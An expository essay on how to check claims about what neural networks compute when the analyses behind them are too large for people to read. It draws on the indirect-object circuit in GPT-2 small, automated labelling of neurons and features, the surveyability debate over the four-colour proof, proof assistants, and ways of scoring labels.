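# Verifying claims about what a neural network computes when no person can check the analysis

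## Interpretability claims and why some analyses are too large to check

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers look inside the network, alter parts of the calculation and watch what changes. They have to work this way because developers design only the training, which produces the network's method but no description of it.

For most of the history of interpretability, a person could read a whole explanation of a network and argue with it. Programs and AI agents now write many of these explanations, and they produce too many, at too great a length, for people to do this. It is not obvious what should then persuade anyone that an explanation is right. The answer depends largely on what the explanation claims and which part of the network it describes.

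### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. The calculation runs in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

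Most current language models are transformers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer's components as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position, the stream holds a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list twice. Attention heads make the first addition. A head working at one position gives a weight to each earlier position (researchers say that it "attends" to them) and brings in information from the positions with the most weight. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units are called neurons, makes the second addition by transforming the numbers at each position separately. Because every component adds its output to the stream, the final state is a sum, and researchers can ask how much each component contributed.

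Researchers began by trying to explain individual neurons, but found that a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads. One hypothesis is that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a combination of activations across many neurons. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. To find features, they often train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations h as a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where the φs are directions from a very large dictionary and nearly all the αs are zero. The resulting features are only candidates, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of them may play no causal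 part in the network's computation.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to a researcher or program, produces a given behaviour. Researchers can test this claim by ablation, which removes a component's output, or by patching, which replaces that output with the component's output on a different input. If the behaviour changes, the component mattered to it, at least on the input tested.

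### The indirect-object circuit

The standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which aims to explain how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject.

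The explanation is that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The more substantive claim is that particular attention heads carry out these steps. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
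|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0; 0.10 less clearly | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; 5.8 and 5.9 less clearly | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
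| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone removes the name movers; several then copy the name instead |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They measured the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. (A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.) They introduced path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly. They paired each sentence with a copy containing three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. Then they ran the network on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with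 its output from the copy, only along the direct route from that head to the network's output, and held every other head at its original value. A sharp fall in the logit difference means that what the head sends along that route matters for the task. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 produced such a fall.

Path patching located the heads but didn't show what they do, so the group ran further tests on each class. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers' inputs as the target, found the four S-inhibition heads, and traced back another step from those.

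The three-step story leaves out some findings, including that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. The group patched in reversed or randomised versions of each signal and approximated the resulting logit difference as 2.31P + 0.99T. P is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an intact, random or reversed name signal. So the heads mostly transmit the repeated name's position, and to a lesser degree which name it is.

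Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The circuit alone still reached 87% of the full network's logit difference. This measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, rather than how plausible it sounds.

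This number is not enough, because an account that omitted the backup heads could have scored just as well. When the group removed all three name movers from the network, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over their work. The group therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to perform similarly after any given set of heads is removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million such sets, far too many to try. Results were reassuring for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a search for sets that would fail the test found some where the circuit and network differed by 3.09, almost as much as the entire effect under study.

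The circuit is therefore incomplete. It also doesn't account for the MLPs, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The explanation is surveyable, a term borrowed from the philosophy of mathematics, meaning that it is short enough for a competent person to follow from beginning to end. Even so, a computer search, rather than anyone's reading, revealed its worst failures.

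### What a claim has to contain

A claim that someone can check has four parts: the component or behaviour it concerns, the explanation of it, the range of inputs it covers and the error it permits. In the standing example, the claim could be that on sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, the 26 heads, doing the jobs in the table, reproduce GPT-2 small's average logit difference to within 15%. The 15% is illustrative, because Wang and colleagues ask for "similar" performance and set no threshold.

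A claim is hard to test if it leaves out the component or the behaviour. For example, "GPT-2 small discards repeated names" doesn't specify what to ablate or what counts as success. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looked for signs of failure inside the same model on the same kind of task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. These numbers need not conflict, because scoring above one rival name is a weaker requirement than being the model's answer. In Wang and colleagues' data, the right name received an average probability of only 49%. Saying only that the model "can do" the task therefore leaves unclear which result would refute the claim.

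Without the explanation, only a list of 26 heads is left. A tester can still check whether those heads suffice for the behaviour, but that is a smaller claim than the explanation. There would be no claims for the tests of copying and of the position signal to confirm or refute.

The range of inputs a claim covers matters just as much. Wang and colleagues added a second mention of the indirect object to their prompts, for example by inserting a sentence in which Mary "had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then scored the wrong name higher than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. This result is a serious counterexample if the claim covers English sentences with an indirect object, but it is outside the claim's range if the claim covers only the original templates. When the range isn't stated, someone defending the claim can choose between these readings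 after seeing the result.

If a claim doesn't state how much error it permits, no discrepancy has to count against it. The circuit falls 13% short of the full network, so it passes if the limit is 15% and fails if it is 10%. Even a stated limit applies only to the average here, so the circuit could meet it and still get many individual sentences wrong.

### Too many parts

An analysis, meaning all the experiments and computation behind an explanation, can be too large for a person to check simply because the network has so many parts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A person would need about two and a half working years to read the labels at one minute each, which is hardly enough time to test them.

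The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe a procedure with a "subject model", whose neurons need explaining, and an "explainer". The explainer receives stretches of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short phrase about what the neuron fires on. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives a typical label, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". The label's score measures how well someone relying on it could predict the neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had labels scoring 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

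A label of this kind also leaves out the neuron's effect on later layers, since it describes only the input that activates the neuron. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops, which could help capitalize the next word or count sentences.

Feature dictionaries further increased the number of items to explain, since a sparse autoencoder can yield millions of features from one model. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimated that it could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with a commercial one, where earlier methods would have cost around $200,000. A person who spent one minute checking each label would need more than twelve years of full-time work.

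EleutherAI's experiments also show how much a label depends on the evidence the explainer receives. When the explainer was given only the excerpts on which a feature fired most strongly, its labels were too narrow to fit the weaker cases. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of activations worked better. One feature fired on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation, and the explainer found little pattern in them. After it was given a list of the tokens whose scores the feature raised ("her", "she", "herself"), it revised its label to say that the feature was related to female pronouns. A reader who sees only the final label cannot tell whether the evidence behind it was good.

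On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project on GPT-2 XL's neurons and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neurons are far more readable than people had thought. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons in 2023. After using current AI tools to study a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objected that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. He also thought that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported.

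A sample of 500 neurons is large enough to estimate a proportion with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But a larger sample would not resolve Nanda's second objection, which is about the definition the proportion is based on. Checking a sample also doesn't show whether the label on a particular neuron outside it is correct, which a person relying on that neuron would need to know.

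### Too intricate, and too much work

An attribution graph traces, for a single prompt, which features influenced which others as the model produced its next token. The features usually come from sparse autoencoders or a related kind of dictionary network that stands in for the MLPs. A reader can check separate feature labels one at a time, but cannot judge a graph by inspecting a few nodes at random, because an error in one feature's label can change the meaning of every path through that feature.

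The number of possible links grows faster than the number of features. In a fixed order, 26 components can have at most 325 direct links, while a thousand can have 499,500. Programs that search for circuits remove the links they calculate to be unimportant, so a person sees only the links that the removal rule kept. Barez and colleagues also note that most current methods explain the choice of only one token, and that summarising the computation behind a longer output remains difficult. A 300-token answer would need 300 graphs and an explanation of how they fit together.

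The work behind a result can be too large to check even when the result is short. By EleutherAI's measurements, the 2023 project's scoring method runs about 24,000 tokens through a language model for every five test excerpts. Scoring 1.5 million features on just five excerpts each would take about 36 billion tokens, and the only visible product would be a column of scores. That method repeats the same procedure for every feature, whereas an agent chooses its next experiment based on the last one. To judge the agent's conclusion properly, a reader would want to know what it tried, what it dropped and why, and that record can be many times longer than the conclusion.

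In 2026, how much of this work agents do varies by task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that programs increasingly find a circuit's components on their own, but explaining what those components do still largely requires people. It proposes what it describes as the first benchmark for agents on the explaining step. Automation has gone further with single features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that both finds and explains features, but warns that explanations can be brittle and that verifying them still takes substantial resources. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which frontier models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were given a model's weights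 as plain text and interpreted and modified them directly. An explanation produced this way may not leave a record of experiments for anyone to check.

Fluency is a poor guide to whether any of these results is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit from published accounts. The answer gets the name movers and the S-inhibition heads broadly right, but it credits the discovery to Anthropic, though Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also lists heads 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard examples of induction heads. In the original paper, the two clear cases are 5.5 and 6.9, and 5.8 is a doubtful one that attends very little to the token in question. A reader can quickly catch these errors by checking the original paper, but no such paper exists for a circuit that only an agent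 has analysed.

### What a reader can still check

When nobody can read the whole analysis, people can still check four things, one of which is whether the claim's predictions hold. If GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause it to make mistakes. A person can test this without reading about attention heads. The repetition did cause mistakes, but Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, so the result is weaker evidence for the explanation than it might seem.

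An explanation can also be checked through its derivation. If it comes with explicit steps that lead from the weights to the conclusion, a simple program can check each one, however many there are. The indirect-object circuit has no such derivation and rests instead on averages over sampled sentences.

People can also inspect the code that does the patching, the rule that removes links from a graph, and the model that writes the labels. They can test each tool on a network whose workings they already know, to see whether it gives the right answer.

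Finally, an analysis can be compared with other analyses. Feature dictionaries have done poorly on this test. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's guide from September 2026, recalls that different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results. Even agreement would not have shown that the results were correct, unless the teams had independent sources of error. For example, two agents that learned about head 5.8 from the same faulty summary will agree about it.

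## Surveyability: what it means for a person to check an argument

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that relied on a long computer calculation and that no mathematician could read through. Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe it, and much of what philosophers now say about surveyability comes from the dispute that followed. Ludwig Wittgenstein had already remarked in 1937 that a proof must be surveyable, and according to *Wittgenstein, Turing, and "Surveyability"* he was reworking ideas of Frege, Hilbert and Turing. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked what follows if mathematicians accept a proof that is not surveyable.

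### What the computer did

The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border get different colours. The proof follows a plan that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. To show that this map cannot exist, Kempe looked for a list of local arrangements of regions, called configurations. The list has to be unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one configuration from it. Each configuration also has to be reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in the smallest five-colour map. Roughly, one shrinks the map at that place, colours the smaller map with four colours, and adjusts the colouring until it works for the original. A list with both properties rules out the smallest five-colour map, and therefore all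 the others.

Kempe's list had only four entries: a region with two, three, four or five neighbours. He handled the first three correctly, but in 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out a mistake in the fourth. Anyone could have read Kempe's argument from beginning to end, yet the mistake had survived for eleven years.

Appel and Haken replaced the faulty case with about 1,500 larger configurations. To find an unavoidable list, they used "discharging", a method introduced by Heinrich Heesch. They represented each region by a point, joined the points of neighbouring regions, and gave each point with k neighbours the charge 6 − k. In the maps that matter for the proof, every point has at least five neighbours and the lines divide the plane into triangles. If there are V points, E lines and F triangles (counting the outside), then 3F = 2E, and Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 gives a total charge of 6V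 − 2E = 12. Moving charge between neighbouring points by a fixed rule keeps the total at 12, so at least one point must end up with a positive charge. The surroundings in which this can happen form an unavoidable list.

For example, suppose a rule moves 1/5 of a unit of charge from each point with five neighbours to every neighbour that has seven or more. A five-neighbour point starts with a charge of 1, so it keeps some charge only if at least one of its neighbours has five or six neighbours. The resulting list has two configurations, a pair of adjacent five-neighbour points and a five-neighbour point next to a six-neighbour point. Neither is reducible, so this rule doesn't prove the theorem. Appel and Haken modified their own procedure about 500 times before every configuration on the list was reducible.

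They did the final discharging by hand, analysing some 10,000 neighbourhoods, and left the reductions to the computer. To test a configuration, a program works through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it and tries to extend each one inwards, if necessary after swapping colours along chains of regions, as Kempe had done. Each extra region in the ring multiplied the computing time by about four, and an earlier program had needed 26 hours for one difficult configuration with a ring of 14. The finished proof contains 1,482 reductions, and the project took 1,200 hours on three computers.

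Appel and Haken thought that someone could check the discharging by hand in a couple of months, but that checking the reductions by hand was virtually impossible. A simpler proof from 1997 uses only 633 configurations, of which 137 have a ring of size 14. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, puts the number of cases for a ring of that size at about 20 million. At one case per second, a person working full time would need almost three years to check one of these configurations and nearly 400 years to check all 137.

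Nobody has yet found a proof of the four-colour theorem that people can check without a computer. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the latest computer-assisted proof, posted in March 2026, which uses 8,202 configurations. It leads to a faster way of colouring maps, but Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, says he would still like a proof without a computer.

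### Tymoczko's argument

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct Tymoczko's reasoning. It runs roughly as follows:

1. As mathematicians have traditionally understood it, a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The last of these means that someone could rewrite it as a series of steps in formal logic.
2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalisable but not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
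3. Mathematicians accept the calculations because they trust the computer, and this trust rests on empirical facts about machines and programs. Running the program is therefore a kind of experiment.
4. So anyone who accepts the theorem must either change the concept of proof or admit that mathematics relies partly on experiment.

Tymoczko accepted the theorem. He described its proof as a traditional one with a gap that an experiment fills, and concluded that this was the first mathematical theorem known a posteriori, meaning partly through experience. To show how much depends on trust in the machine, he imagined a supercomputer that reports a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, with a proof too long and complex for anyone to follow. Whether mathematicians would give up arithmetic or suspect the computer is hard to answer without asking how reliable the computer is, which is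 an empirical question.

Tymoczko uses "survey" ambiguously. Secco and Pereira find that it sometimes means taking in a whole proof at a glance, sometimes verifying it step by step, and sometimes doing the calculations by hand. The second premise is most plausible in the step-by-step sense, and most of the replies read it that way.

### Checking a proof and being a proof

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as mathematicians, its result is a proof in the old sense. People may reasonably worry that the proof contains a mistake, but they don't need a new concept of proof to do so. Teller also pointed out that surveyability comes in degrees and varies with the reader, so a student's failure to follow an expert's argument doesn't make it a different kind of argument.

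On this view, people need surveyability to check a proof, but it isn't part of what makes something a proof. This seems right as an account of the word "proof", and it undermines the first premise. The practical problem remains, however, because someone deciding whether to believe the theorem can rely only on checking the proof. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network could be correct even if nobody could check it, but then nobody would have much reason to believe it.

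In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that running a program has an empirical side but denied that this was new. A person who calculates on paper also relies on empirical facts, such as having copied the figures correctly. Mathematicians at the time disagreed about which kind of calculation to distrust. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty didn't trust the computer and those under forty didn't trust 700 pages of hand calculation. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, credits much of the hand analysis to Appel's 13-year-old daughter and observes that nobody seemed bothered about that analysis, though people worried about errors in the code.

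A check of the hand-made part supported the younger listeners' view. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, examined about 40% of it for a thesis in 1981 and found a significant error in the discharging, which Appel and Haken were able to repair. Earlier, the journal's referees had read the notes on the discharging but tested the reductions with an independent program, and the reductions passed.

There are also proofs without computers that no single person has checked. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra, takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Its leading organiser announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case was unfinished, and closing that gap took two mathematicians until 2004 and over a thousand further pages. Tymoczko could answer that mathematicians as a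 group have surveyed this proof, since somebody has read each part, whereas nobody had gone through the reductions in the four-colour proof. But each mathematician still relies on what the others report, and the gap persisted because many of them believed that a colleague had dealt with it.

The remaining premise is that trusting a computer amounts to trusting an experiment. Tyler Burge rejected it in 1998 by comparing computers with memory and with other people. A mathematician who proves a lemma on Monday and uses it on Tuesday relies on her memory. Unless she has some reason for doubt, she is entitled to do so without first testing her memory and inferring the lemma from the results. Monday's reasoning still supports the lemma. Burge thinks people are similarly entitled to believe what others tell them and to rely on a computer that carries out their reasoning for them. They can lose this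 entitlement, for example if the machine turns out to be faulty.

Burge's view is easiest to accept for a program like the one used in 1976. Its programmers could have said at any moment which configuration it was testing and why that test mattered. Nobody can explain a language model's steps this way when it states a theorem or writes a label for a neuron. People need evidence about how often the model is right before they can trust its output, so Tymoczko's description seems accurate in this case.

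The philosopher Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori. But Secco and Pereira report that he thought a computer's claim to have found a proof could deserve more trust than a person's. How someone knows a result is therefore a separate question from how confident they should be in it, and the second question is the one that matters for analysing networks.

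### Following the steps and grasping the plan

Bassler's *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006) removes some of the ambiguity in "survey" by distinguishing local from global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can verify each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp how the steps together establish the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable, because its plan can be explained in a few paragraphs but a person couldn't check all the reductions in a lifetime.

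Appel relied on something like this when he defended his proof in 1984. He suggested that most mathematicians with some knowledge of computers would be satisfied with a copy of the program, a way to verify the inputs, and evidence that the program had run to the end. A reader who still had doubts could write and run another program, and would then be surveying the method of calculation rather than the calculation itself.

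Even a short proof can be impossible for people to follow. A program once proved, in thirty lines, that a single axiom is enough to define a group (a basic structure in algebra). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) takes this example from the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, who says that no one can follow any two consecutive lines. Programs of this kind take larger steps than people do. The logician John Robinson observed in 1965 that a machine's step need not be simple enough for a person to see at once that it is correct.

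A person can also follow every step of an argument without understanding its overall plan. Someone who knows the rules of a formal logic could confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines and still not understand why the proof takes those steps.

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is closer to the four-colour proof. Its plan (discard the repeated name and output the other) fits into one sentence, but the support for it is a large number of patching experiments that no reader repeats. A clear plan should not make such details more credible. Kempe's plan was clear and correct, but one step of his proof was wrong. Similarly, a reader who knew only the circuit's plan would not have expected the failures that a computer search found in the circuit.

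### What proof assistants changed

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows the rules of the logic. Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq to address a weakness he saw in the 1976 and 1997 proofs of the four-colour theorem. Each combined a text that people could inspect with code that they couldn't. Rerunning the code on the same input provides little reassurance, because the most common cause of error is a programmer's mistake, which the second run will repeat.

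Gonthier began in 2000 by proving formally that part of the 1997 code was correct. This worked, but it showed only that this part of the code did what a formal specification required, and the specification might itself have been wrong. He decided that the only way to settle this was to formalise the proof of the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

Gonthier's formal proof uses a procedure to test each configuration for reducibility, so it doesn't have to write out 20 million cases for each large one. The procedure returns "true" if the test succeeds, and Gonthier proved once that any configuration for which it returns "true" is reducible in the mathematical sense. The proof for any one configuration then takes only a few lines, which apply this general result and run the procedure. Coq performs the calculation as part of checking the proof. Readers don't have to trust the procedure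 or read the proof that it works, because Coq's kernel has checked that proof.

They still have to read the statement of the theorem, including the definitions in it, and they have to trust the kernel. Gonthier accepts that trust in a checker is empirical, since it comes from having run the checker on many inputs. So there is still some truth in Tymoczko's third premise. But far less now depends on it, because the same kernel checks a great many unrelated proofs, and an error in it has many chances to come to light. (Whether the kernel needs a checker of its own is a question for the later section on small trusted checkers.)

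Thomas Hales turned to proof assistants after human referees could not fully check his proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof, which Hales announced in 1998, consisted of some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain of it but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales then started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014.

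Flyspeck removed the need for anyone to check the calculations, but it could not establish whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Kepler conjecture. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, warns that a proof assistant will accept a flawless proof of "a subtly different theorem". This is one form of the specification gap, the difference between the formal statement a program checked and the claim people care about.

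### Proofs that machines write

People planned the four-colour and Kepler proofs and used machines to carry out the steps. AI systems can now do both. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay dated 18 August, Tao (2026) reports that websites collecting open problems, such as the one for Paul Erdős's problems, already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of these, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the argument, and in several cases the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to. Tao thinks it very possible that a major result will soon have a verified proof that no human understands well enough to explain.

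Three weeks later OpenAI announced a candidate. Its proof concludes that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. By Gamburd's account, some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consists of a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean, the formal language of a proof assistant. When Gamburd wrote his essay later that month, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof.

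The central formal statement, which Gamburd reproduces, is only a few lines long: for every positive viscosity, there are a velocity field, a pressure and a force that meet certain conditions, and under this force no smooth solution lasts for all time. A mathematician could read this in a minute, though a mistake could be hidden in the definitions behind the conditions. Even a quick reading shows that the result concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, as Park also notes. The official prize problem allows this version. But the 616,000 lines don't prove that a fluid can "blow up" without an outside force, which someone who had heard only the phrase might assume.

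Gamburd distinguishes a proof that nobody has read from one that nobody could read. The 166-page Navier–Stokes proof appears to be the first kind, since a determined expert could presumably get through it. He expects proofs of the second kind before long, because training rewards the systems for proofs that pass the proof checker, whether or not people can read them. He compares trusting an unread proof to holding a promissory note that any trained person could redeem, whereas people have to accept an unreadable proof on authority. He contrasts both with a related result by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

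The boundary between unread and unreadable is less sharp than Gamburd suggests. At one line per minute, a single reader would need about five working years for the Lean code, but sixty readers could finish in a month. It isn't obvious what they would gain, since the kernel has already checked each step more reliably and none of them would have seen how the whole proof works. The telephone call conveyed the plan but involved almost no checking. So when people can no longer read a formal proof, they mainly lose global surveyability (whether they also lose understanding is a later question). In interpretability there is usually no kernel, so an explanation that nobody has read may not have been checked at all.

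Formal proofs are harder to survey when they repeat the same reasoning. An author can avoid this by proving the repeated piece once as a lemma and referring back to it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 20 October 2026) measures how much proofs have been shortened in this way, as a share of the reduction possible if every repeated piece became a lemma. It compares 96 projects that Aryal compiled from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs. The OpenAI proofs achieve 31% of the possible reduction, and the mathlib proofs achieve 73%.

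Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps if its author writes out every repetition and 400 if the author writes out none. The author would write 562 steps at mathlib's rate and 814 at the OpenAI rate. The extra steps repeat arguments that the reader has already checked, but the reader first has to notice the repetition.

Part of the difference comes from automation, meaning commands that make Lean search for proof steps itself. Among proofs that don't use such commands, the figures are 55% for OpenAI and 86% for mathlib. Aryal also finds that intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, against 13% in mathlib. Many of these claims contribute nothing to the proof, but a reader can't know this in advance. The comparison may somewhat favor mathlib, since people build that library for reuse and few mathematicians polish a first proof to that standard. These differences don't make the AI-written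 proofs less likely to be correct, because repetition doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof.

### Where the comparison with networks fails

It would be convenient if people could verify explanations of neural networks in the same way, by reading the claim and letting a small program check the rest. In one respect, networks are easier to deal with than maps. No one can inspect all of the infinitely many maps, but a trained network is a single object that is completely known, in the sense that all its weights are in a file and anyone with the file can calculate any activation.

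But a claim about a network often has no agreed formal statement. Researchers could formalise some parts of the claim about the indirect-object circuit by defining the sentence templates, the network's arithmetic and the rule for ablating the other heads, and then stating how closely the circuit reproduces the average logit difference. The more interesting part is that certain heads signal that a name has occurred twice. One researcher might take this to mean that the repetition can be read off from the heads' output, and another that altering the output changes which name the model chooses, and the first could be true of a head even if the second is false. Mathematicians had agreed for generations on what it means to colour a map before Gonthier wrote the definition in Coq, but interpretability researchers have no comparable agreement on what it means for a head to signal something.

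Interpretability also relies on experiment in a stronger sense than Tymoczko had in mind. The 1976 program had to cover every colouring of a ring, so if it worked properly, its result settled the matter. The average logit difference in GPT-2 small comes from a sample of generated sentences, so even if it was calculated correctly, it doesn't settle what the model does with other sentences. A proof checker could certify the arithmetic for the whole sample without revealing that a second mention of Mary leads to many more wrong answers, which Wang and colleagues discovered by testing it.

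## Scoring explanations by their predictions

An explanation of a neuron or feature implies predictions, which a program can test without anyone reading the explanation. For example, if a neuron fires on references to films, it should be active on a film review and inactive on a recipe. Confidence in a good score should depend on which texts the test included and whether a worthless explanation would also have scored well.

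### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL used simulation scoring. A language model receives a neuron's label and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Most of the 2023 labels, which described neurons, scored badly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labels for features from sparse autoencoders score significantly higher than labels for neurons, so the 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest.

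Simulation tends to give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" has high recall, because it covers nearly all the cases in which the feature fires, but low precision, because it also covers many in which it doesn't. If a 64-token excerpt contains "stop" twice and the feature fires on only one of them, the broad label still scores about 0.70. If the only "stop" in the excerpt follows "don't", the label scores a perfect 1. Testers usually combine random text, where "stop" is uncommon, with the excerpts on which the feature fires most strongly, where "stop" nearly always follows "don't" or "won't". The mistake therefore lowers the label's score only slightly.

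Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less compute and treat a label as a classifier. In detection, a language model is given the label and a mixture of excerpts, and predicts which ones make the feature fire. In fuzzing, the tester marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. For the "stop" feature, marking "stop" in "we won't stop at the bridge" is correct and marking "bridge" is incorrect. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

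A label that names the right token but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted samples of text. The scores agreed moderately with these ratings, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. EleutherAI had earlier noticed that the scoring model in fuzzing failed to recognise excerpts with wrongly marked tokens, even though these excerpts should expose an imprecise label.

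A feature's score also depends heavily on choices unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the labels' wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, on both models and all four scores tested. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

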